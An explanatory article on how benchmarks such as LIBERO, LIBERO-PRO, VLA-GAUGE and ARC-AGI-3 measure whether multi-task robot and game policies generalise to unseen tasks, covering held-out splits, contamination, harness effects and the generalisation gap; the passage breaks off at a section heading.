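# Generalisation to unseen tasks in multi-task decision models: what counts as evidence and how benchmarks measure it

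## Models trained on many tasks and how they are tested

In machine learning, a policy is a model that takes in observations, such as camera images, game screens or lines of text, and outputs actions, such as motor commands, button presses or words. For a long time researchers mostly trained a separate policy for each task, with one network for a game and another for stacking blocks. A multi-task policy is a single network, with one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), that learns many tasks at once, sometimes several hundred.

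Developers often add that such a model generalises, meaning that it can handle tasks it was not trained on. This claim needs separate evidence, because a model can do well on hundreds of trained tasks and still fail on a new one. In *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) treat shared weights as a fact about how developers built a model, and transfer to an unseen game as a claim that needs an additional test.

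### One network for many kinds of input and action

A single network can handle many tasks because engineers can convert very different data into one format. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, processes tokens, units that each represent a piece of the input. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a transformer can process any input that can be organised into a set or sequence of tokens.

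Images and actions must be converted into tokens before the network can use them. *RT-1* (2022) describes an early policy for a real robot that takes in a written task description and a history of six camera images. An image network compresses each image into eight tokens, 48 in all. The policy's output divides each dimension of the robot's movement into 256 bins. Suppose the gripper's sideways motion ranges from 5 cm left to 5 cm right (made-up numbers). Each bin is then about 0.4 mm wide, and a move of 2 cm to the right becomes bin 179, counting from zero. The network produces that number much as a chatbot produces its next word.

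At test time the model runs in a loop. Google DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes this loop for Gato, a model that plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with the same weights. Software turns the latest observation into tokens and appends them to the sequence. The network then produces the tokens of the next action one at a time. The software decodes these into an action, such as a button press, and sends it to the game or robot, which returns a new observation. The loop and the weights are the same for every task, so only the context (an instruction, a demonstration or the look of the screen) can lead the network to produce one kind of output rather than another.

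A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. VLAs no longer all output these actions as tokens. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) describes the usual current design as a large pretrained vision-language model joined to a separate part that generates the movements, often several steps at once.

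### Three families of test

Of the task families, robot manipulation has the most physical detail. LIBERO, a widely used simulation benchmark, has 130 tasks for one type of robot arm. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) lists many of the instructions, including one to put a white mug on a plate and a chocolate pudding to the right of the plate. Each task comes with 50 successful demonstrations for training. In the test, the simulator checks whether the objects ended up in the instructed positions.

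Games put more weight on exploration. ARC Prize (2026) describes its benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, as a collection of turn-based puzzle games in which players get no instructions, rules or stated goals. At each step, the model receives a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). One game, cd82, has six levels. The player has to find out by trial what each action does and what counts as winning, then carry that knowledge to the next level.

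Tests with written instructions range from text-only tasks to operating a whole computer. In a text-only task, a language model might have to rewrite a paragraph in the past tense, and a grader checks the answer. In a software task, the model receives screenshots and outputs clicks and keystrokes. When the instruction is to turn on flight mode on a phone, the model succeeds if flight mode is on at the end.

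*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) introduced a single agent for manipulation, navigation, video games and user interfaces.

### The basic terms

Take a robot with the instruction to put a mug on a plate.

| Term | Meaning | With the mug and the plate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | A goal in a kind of environment | Get a mug onto a plate on a kitchen table |
| Task instance | One concrete start of a task | A white mug stands 20 cm left of the plate, handle to the wall |
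| Rollout | One complete attempt at an instance, up to success, failure or the time limit | The arm drops the mug and time runs out: one failed rollout |
| In-distribution task | A task of which the training data contained examples, even if the test instances are new | The data include 50 demonstrations of mugs going onto plates; today's mug stands in a new spot |
| Held-out task | A task whose data the developers deliberately kept out of a stated stage of training | The developers deleted every mug-on-plate demonstration before training on their robot data |
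| Unseen task | A task the model has in fact met at no stage of training | No mug-on-plate examples in any of the data, including the data behind the model the developers started from |
| Zero-shot test | A test with no examples of the task | The robot gets the instruction and nothing else |
| Few-shot test | A test with a small, stated number of examples | Five demonstrations accompany the instruction |
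| Fine-tuning | Further training of an already trained model on data from a particular task | The developers train on 50 new mug-on-plate demonstrations before the test |

Once developers have fine-tuned a model on 50 demonstrations of putting a mug on a plate, that task is in-distribution, even if it was unseen before. A good score afterwards may show that the model learns quickly, but it is no longer a zero-shot result.

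Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, give a formal version of what a robot test measures. They write a task instance as (*l*, *e*, *G*), where *l* is the instruction, *e* is the environment (the surroundings, the objects and their starting positions) and *G* is a success check that returns 1 when the state of the world satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise. The score of a policy π is its probability of success within a time limit *H*:

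J(π) = P[ *G*(*s*ₜ, *l*) = 1 for some *t* ≤ *H* ]

Here *s*ₜ is the state at step *t*. Testers estimate this probability by running many rollouts and reporting the fraction that succeed. LIBERO's protocol calls for 50 rollouts per task. With 50 rollouts, a policy with a true success rate of 90% will usually score between 82% and 98% on a single task because of chance.

### Why a high score on trained tasks can mislead

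*LIBERO* (2023) was designed to study how knowledge transfers between tasks, so it set aside 90 short tasks for pretraining and ten long ones for later learning. VLA developers now commonly fine-tune on demonstrations of the same tasks they test on. Zhou and colleagues point out that a test instance typically has the same instruction, surroundings, objects and success check as a training instance, with only slightly different starting positions. A policy could do well on such a test by storing one motion per task and adjusting it a little.

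Grachev and colleagues built something close to that to see how well it would perform. They stored every second frame of 1,693 demonstrations, about 137,000 entries, each with the movements that followed it. At test time, their program finds the 13 stored moments that most resemble the present one in camera image, robot position, instruction, elapsed time and recent history. It then blends the movements that followed them, giving more weight to closer matches. The method involves no policy training. It succeeded in 91.7% of 2,000 rollouts, compared with 97.7% for the best VLA in the comparison.

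The program does somewhat more than replay a recording, since its success rate fell to 78.6% when it copied only the single nearest demonstration. Still, every movement it makes is a mixture of demonstrated ones, and for a task outside its memory it can only draw on demonstrations of other tasks. A LIBERO score around 90% is therefore compatible with little or no ability on new tasks. The score doesn't show that VLAs work by lookup, but it can't rule that out, so claims of generalisation need a different test.

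In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language-action model (VLA) on demonstrations of a real robot putting each of four coloured cubes on the plate of the same colour. The robot then succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts on the four demonstrated pairs, but in only 9 of 60 on the twelve pairs whose colours differed, although the demonstrations had covered every cube and every plate. The generalisation gap is the mean score on in-distribution tasks minus the mean score on held-out tasks, here 95% − 15% = 80 percentage points. In one failure, the robot was supposed to put the blue cube on the green plate, and it picked up the correct cube but put it on the blue plate. A different training method using the same demonstrations raised the number of successes on the mixed pairs from 9 to 43, so the demonstrations contained much useful information that ordinary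 fine-tuning had not extracted.

Developers can't demonstrate every task a robot might be given. Thirty kinds of object and thirty places to put them make 900 pairings, which would require 45,000 demonstrations at 50 each. The pretraining set in *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) has 30,000 human demonstrations for 300 kitchen tasks. The owner of a household robot will also ask for things that don't involve pairing an object with a place. A score on trained tasks therefore measures performance only on tasks that developers anticipated.

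### Questions to put to a claim

1. How new were the tasks? The label "unseen" settles little, because people use it for different things. In *EBench* (2026), a robot benchmark with 26 tasks, the "unseen" validation episodes have new objects swapped into the same tasks. Even "task" can shrink. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the word for a setting that stays fixed during one episode, and by that usage a mug in a new spot could be a new task. With games, as Luo and colleagues note, developers may hold out a level, a mode or an entire game.

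2. Had the model seen them anyway? Held-out is a statement about what developers did at one stage, while unseen is a fact about the model that somebody has to check. Nasiriany and colleagues kept 16 multi-step kitchen tasks out of their own training data, but three of the four models they tested started from publicly released versions with earlier training behind them. If test tasks, their answers or close copies of them got into any of the training data, the test suffers from contamination. This is a particular worry with language models, whose training data include much of the public web.

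3. What help did it get? Demonstrations and fine-tuning are the obvious kinds. A less obvious one is the harness, the software around the model during a test, which supplies prompts, memory and tools. In July 2026 no leading model on the public leaderboard for cd82 had solved a level beyond the first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and compacted long histories. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave that newer model 62.7% on the benchmark with a standard harness. With OpenAI's harness the figure was 99.9%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. A score like this belongs to the model and the harness together.

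4. Compared with whom? ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with the number people need when they play for the first time, as Zeng and colleagues explain. Google DeepMind reported Gato's results as percentages of an expert score, where the expert is the agent that produced the training data for the task. That agent may be much better than a person or much worse, so "90% of expert" has no fixed meaning in human terms.

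5. How did the testers combine the scores? *NF-VLA* (2026) reports 98.35% on LIBERO, which is 1,967 successes in 2,000 rollouts. Of the 33 failures, 11 fell in just two tasks, both involving drawers. An average can hide a lot more than that when it mixes trained and held-out tasks. The best model in *RoboCasa365* averaged 20.0% over 50 tasks, made up of 43.0% on 18 single-skill tasks, 9.6% on 16 multi-step tasks from the training set and 4.4% on the 16 held-out ones. At the same success rates, a benchmark with 40 single-skill tasks and ten held-out ones would have given this model about 35%.

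## How new a task is, from a new instance to a new domain

A claim that a robot generalises can be tested only if it specifies the training tasks, the test tasks, the rule that separates them and the result that would count as failure. For example, developers might collect demonstrations with 30 objects and 30 places, omit 100 of the 900 pairings, and predict that the policy will succeed in at least 60% of rollouts on those 100 pairings with no further data. This prediction is specific enough to test, though it doesn't cover a 31st object.

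### Training contexts and test contexts

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a policy learns from rewards, has a standard notation for this. A Markov decision process describes one environment: its states, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward, and where episodes start. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a contextual version, which adds a variable *c*, the context. The context fixes everything about an episode except the set of possible actions:

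- the starting state, *p*(*s*₀ | *c*)
- what each action *a* leads to, *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *c*)
- the reward, *R*(*s*, *a*, *c*)
- what the policy observes, *φ*(*s*, *c*)

The context stays constant during an episode and may change between episodes. For the robot with the mug and the plate, *c* would include the instruction, the mug's position, shape and weight, the friction of the table and what counts as success. The policy may observe only part of this. For example, it is given the instruction but has to infer the mug's weight by lifting it.

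A tester then chooses two sets of contexts, *C*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ and *C*ₜₑₛₜ. If J(π, *c*) is the probability that policy π succeeds in context *c*, its score on a set is the average:

J(π, *C*) = mean of J(π, *c*) over contexts *c* drawn from *C*

(Kirk and colleagues use the expected total reward, which is the same number when a task pays 1 for success and 0 otherwise.)

The notation does not specify what differs between the two sets, so the same words can describe very different claims. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), the contexts vary physical properties such as gravity and friction, while the reward function stays fixed. A mug robot could pass such a test and still be unable to put the mug anywhere but on the plate. In Procgen, a suite of generated video games, the context is the random seed of a level. Policies train on 200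 seeds and are tested on the full range. The seed is an arbitrary number, so it does not show how a new level differs from the training levels. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend benchmarks in which the tester can also set individual factors directly.

### What the generalisation gap leaves out

With two sets of contexts, the generalisation gap becomes a formula:

Gap(π) = J(π, *C*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ) − J(π, *C*ₜₑₛₜ)

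Ranking policies by the gap between their success rates on trained and held-out tasks can favour the worse policy. Suppose policy A succeeds on 20% of rollouts on trained tasks and 18% on held-out ones, while policy B succeeds on 95% and 60%. A has the smaller gap, at 2 percentage points to B's 35, but B does better on both kinds of task and succeeds more than three times as often on the held-out ones. Using the ratio of the two rates also favours A, which keeps 90% of its trained performance while B keeps 63%. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero.

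The gap also mixes newness with difficulty, because held-out tasks may be harder or easier than the trained ones. One way to separate the two is to train a second copy of B with the held-out tasks included. If that copy reaches only 65% on them, 30 points of B's 35-point gap come from the tasks' difficulty and 5 from their newness.

The gap between training and test performance can still be worth reporting. Kirk and colleagues note that benchmark tasks are often quite unlike the tasks a policy will eventually be used for, and that someone deploying a policy may prefer one whose performance won't fall far below what it showed in training. They would use the gap to choose between policies with similar test scores, or when this assurance matters more than the best average performance. Their main recommendation is to look at test performance first, which seems right, since the gap is close to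 useless without the training and test scores behind it.

### Inside, between and beyond the training data

How hard a test is depends on where its contexts lie relative to the training contexts. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with friction and gravity. During training, either one varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. On a chart with friction on one axis and gravity on the other, the training contexts form two lines that meet at a corner.

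A test with friction 0.7 and gravity 1 is interpolation, because it falls on one of the training lines. A test with both at 0.8 is what the survey calls combinatorial interpolation, because training included each value but never the two together. A test with friction 0.2 is extrapolation, because training never used friction below 0.5.

The survey gives two definitions of the middle category, and they can conflict. The first is values seen separately but not in combination. The second is the area inside the convex hull of the training contexts (the outline a rubber band would make around them). Here the hull is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5). The survey's example of recombination, with friction and gravity both at 0.5, fits the first definition but lies outside the triangle, so a tester has to state which definition applies.

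Many factors in a robot task have no natural order; a mug isn't "between" a bowl and a spoon. Kirk and colleagues rank interpolation along an ordered factor as likely the easiest kind of generalisation, followed by new combinations that involve an unordered factor, then extrapolation along an ordered factor. They rank a new value of an unordered factor, such as a kind of object or a verb that never occurred in training, as the hardest. They see no reason to expect a standard reinforcement learning policy to handle such values correctly unless it gets prior knowledge from elsewhere. Most current robot policies get some from the pretrained models they start from.

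### A ladder for the mug and the plate

These distinctions order versions of the mug task from least to most new. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, ran tests that correspond to most of these levels. They took three VLAs trained on Bridge V2, a public set of robot demonstrations, and trained them further on a mixture of that data and new demonstrations of four tasks: put a carrot on a plate, put a knife on a plate, flip a pot upright and put a plate in the sink. They then changed one thing at a time and gave each model five attempts per condition. The last column adds up the three models' results.

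| What is new | With the mug and the plate | Examples from Gao and colleagues | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | The demonstrated task | The four tasks as demonstrated | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| Position | The mug stands where no demonstrated mug stood | Carrot farther away, pot at an angle | 63 of 120 (53%) |
| Shape | A tall, narrow mug | Baby carrot, thinner pot | 14 of 60 (23%) |
| Pairing | The mug goes into a bowl the robot knows from other tasks | Carrot into the sink, plate onto the counter | 13 of 30 (43%) |
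| Motion | Turn the mug a quarter circle where it stands | Rotate the knife, move the pot to the left | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Robot or domain | A different arm, or a mug in a video game | Not tested | – |

Success with new positions shows that the policy adjusts its movements to the camera images. It is not evidence about new tasks, because the goal and the objects are the same as in the demonstrations. The lookup program of Grachev and colleagues passed a mild version of this test on LIBERO. Failure is more informative than success, because a policy that fails when a mug is moved 10 cm to the left has probably learned little more than a fixed trajectory.

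Success with a new shape shows that the grasp adapts to the object, but only to the extent that the shape requires a different grasp. A second mug with the same handle may require no adaptation. The baby carrot did require it, and the three models put it on the plate in 2 of 15 attempts, compared with 12 of 15 for the ordinary carrot.

The new pairing is the first level at which the goal itself is new. To succeed, a policy must use the instruction to choose among things it has learned separately, but it need not make any new movements. In the table's two examples, the carrot went into the sink in 13 of 15 attempts, but the plate never reached the counter. One possible reason is that Bridge V2 has demonstrations of other things going into sinks, so the carrot's destination may have been more familiar than the four tasks suggest.

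VLAs have generalised poorly to new motions. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains that a VLA can move a coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift because it recognises the singer and knows how to move a can, but it can't untie a shoelace unless the robot data included that skill. The paper's own model, which predicts video along with actions, made more than twice as much progress on new tasks and environments as the best VLAs it was compared with. In *World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis* (2026), a model with action data from 45 tasks failed almost entirely at hitting a block with a hammer, one of five tasks kept for testing. It learned the hitting movement after further training on videos of those five tasks, without any record of the robot's actions, but the task was then no longer unseen.

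Newer models do better at this level. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports a robot that spins a desk fan, presses the plunger of a French press and wipes headphones with a cloth, although nobody had collected robot data for those tasks. Success rates were often above 90% on seen tasks and between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. These successes don't show whether the movements were new, since wiping headphones may be close to wiping something else in the data.

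Testing a model on a new robot can be another case of recombination. Ai and colleagues had their model fold shirts on a large two-armed robot for which they had no laundry data, and it succeeded in 80% of attempts. The training data did contain shirt folding on smaller robots and other tasks on the large one. The test was still demanding because the model had to grasp the cloth from a different angle than in the demonstrations, but it isn't evidence about a robot that appears nowhere in the data. Ye and colleagues did move their model to such a robot, using 30 minutes of unstructured recordings from it. The tasks in that test could still be zero-shot, but the transfer to the robot wasn't, because the model had used data from it.

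The contextual formalism doesn't cover a new domain with different controls, say a gamepad instead of a robot arm, because the context *c* can change everything except the set of actions. A claim of generalisation to such a domain therefore requires a shared action format, such as Gato's tokens.

The rungs order tasks by how much is new, which doesn't always match how difficult they are. In the table, results were better on new pairings than on new shapes. An older ladder, in *VIMA* (Jiang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), goes from new placements to new combinations of shape and texture, then new objects, and finally new tasks. The paper calls each level strictly harder than the one before, but its own model lost little over the first three levels, and the large drop came with new tasks for every method tested. *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation*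 (2024) treats failure at the last level as an inability to combine known skills. That may be too specific, since a model can also fail a new task because the task is longer or needs more precision.

### Why one change brings others with it

Ordering tasks from a new instance to a new domain puts them on a single scale, but tasks can change in several ways. Gao and colleagues' scheme, ★-Gen, sorts changes by how they affect a policy's inputs and outputs. A change is visual if the starting image differs, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. A change can be one, two or all three of these, which gives seven categories, and the scheme divides those into 22 axes.

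Suppose a policy has been trained to put a mug on a plate. A new tablecloth is a purely visual change, and rewording the instruction as "Put the thing for drinking coffee on the plate" is a purely semantic one. Using a mug that looks the same but weighs twice as much is a purely behavioural change, which the policy can't detect before lifting the mug. Moving the mug is both a visual and a behavioural change, because it alters the image and the required motion.

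Often the tester cannot avoid changing several things at once. If the instruction is to pick up the purple cup and the tester swaps in a blue one, the instruction has to change too. Replacing a carrot with a zucchini changes the image, the wording and the grasp, so a failure could come from any of the three. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats this entanglement as a central problem of benchmark design. A tester can reduce it by also testing partial changes, such as the same carrot with a new description and a carrot of a different size with the original description.

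Two partial changes lowered success more than most of the changes that make a task new. In one condition, Gao and colleagues left the carrot scene untouched but asked for "the object that is on the counter" instead of the carrot. The correct motion was exactly the one in the demonstrations, yet seven versions of the models failed in all 35 of their combined attempts. When the researchers moved the camera, the models succeeded once in 35 attempts. Neither change has a place on the ladder, because neither makes the task new.

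The models in this first case study generally handled language poorly, even though they are built on language models. Using a larger language model brought no statistically significant improvement on the semantic axes. More varied robot data raised success from 22% to 48% on changes that affect both image and motion. Models that did well on one visual axis tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.84, but the correlation among the semantic axes was about zero (−0.07). These figures are rough because there were so few models, but they suggest that a policy's results on paraphrases won't predict how it handles a phrase like "the object on the counter".

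The second case study used a two-armed robot, longer tasks such as folding a dress, and a large private dataset. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device outperformed the two other models throughout. It also followed instructions that had been translated into another language, which the other two almost entirely failed to do.

### New to the system or new to its developers

So far, "new" has meant new to the model. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet calls the ability to handle such situations system-centric generalisation. His stricter term, developer-aware generalisation, treats the developers as part of the system, so the situations must be new to them too.

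Suppose a team knows that the test task will be putting the mug on the plate. It removes every demonstration of that task from the training data, then records 500 demonstrations of putting cups on saucers. The test task is still held out, but the team has done part of the generalising by working out which data would help. Chollet's extreme example is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its programmer had already worked out the abstract form of the puzzles and written the solution into the code.

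Chollet doesn't accept a long list of tasks as a test of flexibility, because developers who know the list in advance can practise for it, and a longer list then only measures more skills. To test the stricter sense, someone other than the developers must choose the tasks and keep them secret until the model is final. Chollet mentions two competitions that test on unseen tasks, the Animal-AI Olympics and a contest in general video game playing. ARC-AGI-3 also uses hidden games.

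The stricter sense isn't always relevant. Chollet grants that performance on specific tasks is the right measure when those tasks are all anyone wants from the system. Whether the developers anticipated a task matters to the owner of a household robot, but not to a factory that needs a robot for twelve known jobs.

### If every boundary is a convention

These distinctions are arguably arbitrary. People could disagree about whether putting a cup on a saucer is a different task from putting a mug on a plate, and the formalism doesn't settle the question because position, object and goal are all parts of *c*. Gao and colleagues concede that their axes are subjective, and they don't measure how far a changed task is from the original. Ai and colleagues find it hard to determine which tasks are truly unseen because their dataset is so large and varied. For some tests, they can say only that they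 did not deliberately collect relevant data.

No natural boundary separates one degree of novelty from the next, but a test only needs a boundary that the testers publish, preferably before they have results, and that others can apply. *Zero-WAM* (2026) lists which of the 50 tasks in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulation benchmark it uses for what purpose. Robot demonstrations come from 43 of them, and the other seven are only for testing. Readers may find some of the seven too similar to the 43, but they can use the list to identify which.

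*Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulations in Cross-task Generalization* (2025) grades test tasks by how new they are. Its benchmark, AGNOSTOS, has 18 training tasks and 23 test tasks. Thirteen of the test tasks share a kind of object or a motion with the training tasks (Level 1), and ten share neither (Level 2). PerAct, one of the policies compared, succeeded on 19.0% of Level 1 attempts and 7.6% of Level 2 attempts. Someone who thinks a task isn't new if it shares a motion with the training tasks can use the Level 2 figure alone.

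A rule like this makes a claim testable, but the claim covers only what the rule covers. Another policy in the comparison, RVT, averaged 11.3% on Level 2, mostly because it succeeded 89.3% of the time on one task with a USB stick. The benchmark's creators published results for each task, so a reader who doubts that this one counts as new can exclude it. RVT's average over the other nine tasks is 2.7%.

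## Holding out tasks in robot benchmarks

To test a robot policy on new tasks, a benchmark designer has to decide what to keep out of the training data. Designers have held out whole tasks, scenes, pairings of object and goal, or only an object's position. Developers tend to report the results of all these tests as generalisation.

### Meta-World, CALVIN and LIBERO

Meta-World, from 2019, has 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Among its evaluation protocols, MT50 trains and tests a policy on all 50 tasks, while ML45 trains it on 45 and tests it on the other five. A high MT50 score shows that one network can learn many tasks, but of the two, only ML45 provides evidence about new tasks. ML45 isn't a zero-shot test, because it is meant for meta-learning (training a policy to learn new tasks quickly) and gives the policy practice attempts on each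 test task before scoring.

Five test tasks are also very few. Each counts for 20 percentage points, and two of them are locking and unlocking a door, so a policy that is good with that lock can score 40% from those two tasks alone.

Researchers still use Meta-World for multi-task reinforcement learning, but it suits VLAs less well because its tasks come without written instructions. The benchmark comparison in *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta-World as having no controlled variation in images, wording or motion.

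CALVIN, from 2021, holds out a scene rather than a task. It has four versions of a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door and switches, which differ in their textures and the positions of these fixtures. In the hardest split, a policy trains on desks A, B and C and is tested on desk D, where it must follow chains of five instructions. Every task in the test also occurs in the training data, so success on desk D shows that a policy can perform familiar tasks, such as opening a drawer, at an unfamiliar desk, but not that it can perform unseen tasks. Developers still report CALVIN scores, though Zhou and colleagues describe its adoption as limited compared with LIBERO's.

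The use of LIBERO has changed the most since its release. VLA developers now mostly use four suites of ten tasks each. Spatial varies an object's position, Object varies which object the robot must move, Goal has ten goals in one scene, and Long has longer tasks. Developers usually train and test on the same 40 tasks, so LIBERO, which began as a benchmark like Meta-World's ML45, is now used like MT50. According to Zhou and colleagues, virtually all recent work on VLAs reports results on LIBERO.

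### How LIBERO-PRO defeats a memorised motion

One LIBERO task is to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and place it in a basket. In the standard test, a policy can succeed by repeating the demonstrated motion with small corrections. LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, includes two changes that prevent this.

1. In a position change, the tester swaps the dressing and the soup and leaves everything else alone. The instruction still names the dressing, and the success check still requires the dressing in the basket. A policy that repeats the old motion delivers the soup and fails.
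2. In a task change, the tester leaves the scene as it was in training and requests the soup. The success check now requires the soup. A policy that repeats the old motion delivers the dressing and fails.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use both changes in *APT* and point out that replaying training trajectories fails in either case. But only the task change requires the policy to use the instruction. After a position change, a policy could succeed without it by always going for the dressing bottle, as it learned to do in such scenes. After a task change, the first camera image is the same as in training, so only the instruction can lead the policy to do something else. Both changes stay close to the training data, which contains the same objects and kinds of movement. A task change is roughly a new pairing on the ladder from new positions to new domains.

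OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 all succeed in more than 90% of attempts on standard LIBERO. After either position changes or task changes, OpenVLA and π0 scored 0% in all four suites. After position changes, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts on the Goal suite and between 8% and 20% on the other three. After task changes, its success rate never exceeded 1%.

When Zhou and colleagues moved an object away from its usual place, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero beyond 0.2 units of distance in the simulator, while π0.5 continued to succeed up to about twice that distance. When they removed the dressing altogether, the gripper still closed on the empty spot. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm reached for the dressing with nearly the same motion as before.

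All ten tasks in the Goal suite take place in one scene, so a policy has to use the instruction to tell them apart. π0.5 does this very reliably on the trained tasks, but its success rate on new tasks in that scene was 0%. It seems to use the instruction as a label for one of ten learned motions. Xu and colleagues describe this as a common pattern in VLAs and trace it to the training data. A demonstration contains many images, each with its own movement, but only one instruction, so a policy can usually predict the next movement from the image alone. To counter this, they train the movement-generating part of a VLA on images without any instructions, then add the instructions in a second stage. The best version averaged 27% success over the position and task changes, compared with 11% for π0.5.

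### New conditions are not new tasks

LIBERO-Plus, another variant, keeps LIBERO's tasks and mostly changes the conditions around them: camera, lighting, background, sensor noise, instruction wording, layout and the robot's starting pose. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two policies on LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO. One is π0.5, fine-tuned on demonstrations of every LIBERO task. The other is Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose vision-language model that they trained by trial and error in the LIBERO simulator, without demonstrations. They took the figures for π0.5 from earlier publications.

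| Test | π0.5, success rate | Trained Qwen model, success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 85.7% | 62.2% |
| LIBERO-PRO, instruction reworded | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects restyled | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| LIBERO-PRO, positions swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| LIBERO-PRO, new task in a trained scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |

On LIBERO-Plus, the policies lose 11 and 12 points, and π0.5 keeps its lead. The order reverses in the last two rows, where the demonstrated motion is no longer the right one, so the LIBERO-Plus result alone doesn't show that π0.5 generalises better. Averaging the LIBERO-PRO scores also hides the reversal. π0.5's mean over the four kinds of change is 53.3%, from two scores near 96% and two of 21% and 1%.

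Colosseum V2 has 28 tasks for one- and two-armed robots and 19 changes that can be applied to them, most of which are purely visual in ★-Gen's terms. Morgan and colleagues trained each policy on 100 demonstrations of every task, so no tasks were held out. They then ran 200 attempts for each combination of task and change.

A policy can score well under this benchmark's instruction changes by ignoring the instruction. When Morgan and colleagues reworded the instructions, ACT, a small policy trained from scratch, lost less than 1% of its success rate, while π0.5 lost 19% on the one-armed tasks. They suspect that ACT ignores the instruction. Its success rate hardly changed even when they gave it the instruction for a different task, which means that it kept doing the original task and the benchmark still counted this as success. LIBERO-PRO makes almost the same change, but its success check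 follows the new instruction, so a policy that ignores language gets no credit.

Most of these tests change one condition at a time, which understates how much performance drops when several change together. In VLA-GAUGE, Xiao and colleagues disturbed the image, the layout and the arm's movements in combination, and 12 VLAs kept an average of 2.9% of their undisturbed performance. That figure is a near-worst case, because the researchers chose the combination for how badly it affected two reference models.

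Some designers avoid held-out tasks because policies do so badly on them. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulation benchmark with 44 tasks and states that the ideal test would use only unseen tasks. The company still supplies demonstrations for its tasks because current policies typically need them. The best policy it tested scored 53.9% in distribution and 34.3% out of distribution, but the out-of-distribution tests mainly use new objects, layouts and appearances in tasks that have demonstrations.

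### VLA-GAUGE

VLA-GAUGE, from October 2026, has the most systematic split of the LIBERO variants. Xiao and colleagues built 270 scenarios in the LIBERO simulator and divided them into six suites of 45, which cover recognising objects, understanding wording, everyday knowledge, spatial relations, choosing actions and combining several steps. Each suite has two parts, both defined relative to the LIBERO training data that all the tested models share.

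The in-distribution part keeps LIBERO's task structures and layout rules and varies only the factor that the suite tests, within the range that LIBERO's data cover. The out-of-distribution part adds something missing from those data, such as a new category of object, form of instruction or combination of steps. The researchers kept goals and success criteria as similar as they could, so that a lower score in the spatial suite, for example, would suggest that spatial relations were the cause.

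They tested the publicly released versions of 12 VLAs without further training, using 50 rollouts per scenario, or 13,500 per model. The mean scores were 32.9% in distribution and 7.2% out of distribution. The out-of-distribution score was lower in 71 of the 72 combinations of model and suite, and zero in 32. Tasks with several steps were the hardest, and nine of the 12 models never succeeded on out-of-distribution tasks of this kind.

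One model, π0.5, raises the means. It scored 64.1% and 45.5%, while the other 11 averaged about 30% and 4%, so 7.2% describes neither π0.5 nor the rest very well. Xiao and colleagues suggest that π0.5 benefits from its more varied training data. If so, some of the tasks may not have been new to it. They acknowledge that they can't fully verify what any of the models saw in pretraining, so "out of distribution" means that a task is absent from LIBERO, which is a weaker condition than being unseen by the model.

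SimpleVLA-RL has a reported score of 99.1% on LIBERO but 8.0% on VLA-GAUGE, where it ranks second to last. It scored 12.3% on the in-distribution part of VLA-GAUGE and 0.9% on the out-of-distribution part, so most of the drop from 99.1% occurs even on scenarios within LIBERO's range. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how narrow the standard LIBERO test is than of how poorly the model handles new tasks. Some of the drop may also come from the time limit, which is 1.1 times the average number of steps that people needed, so a policy that works correctly but slowly fails.

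### When training data are aimed at the test

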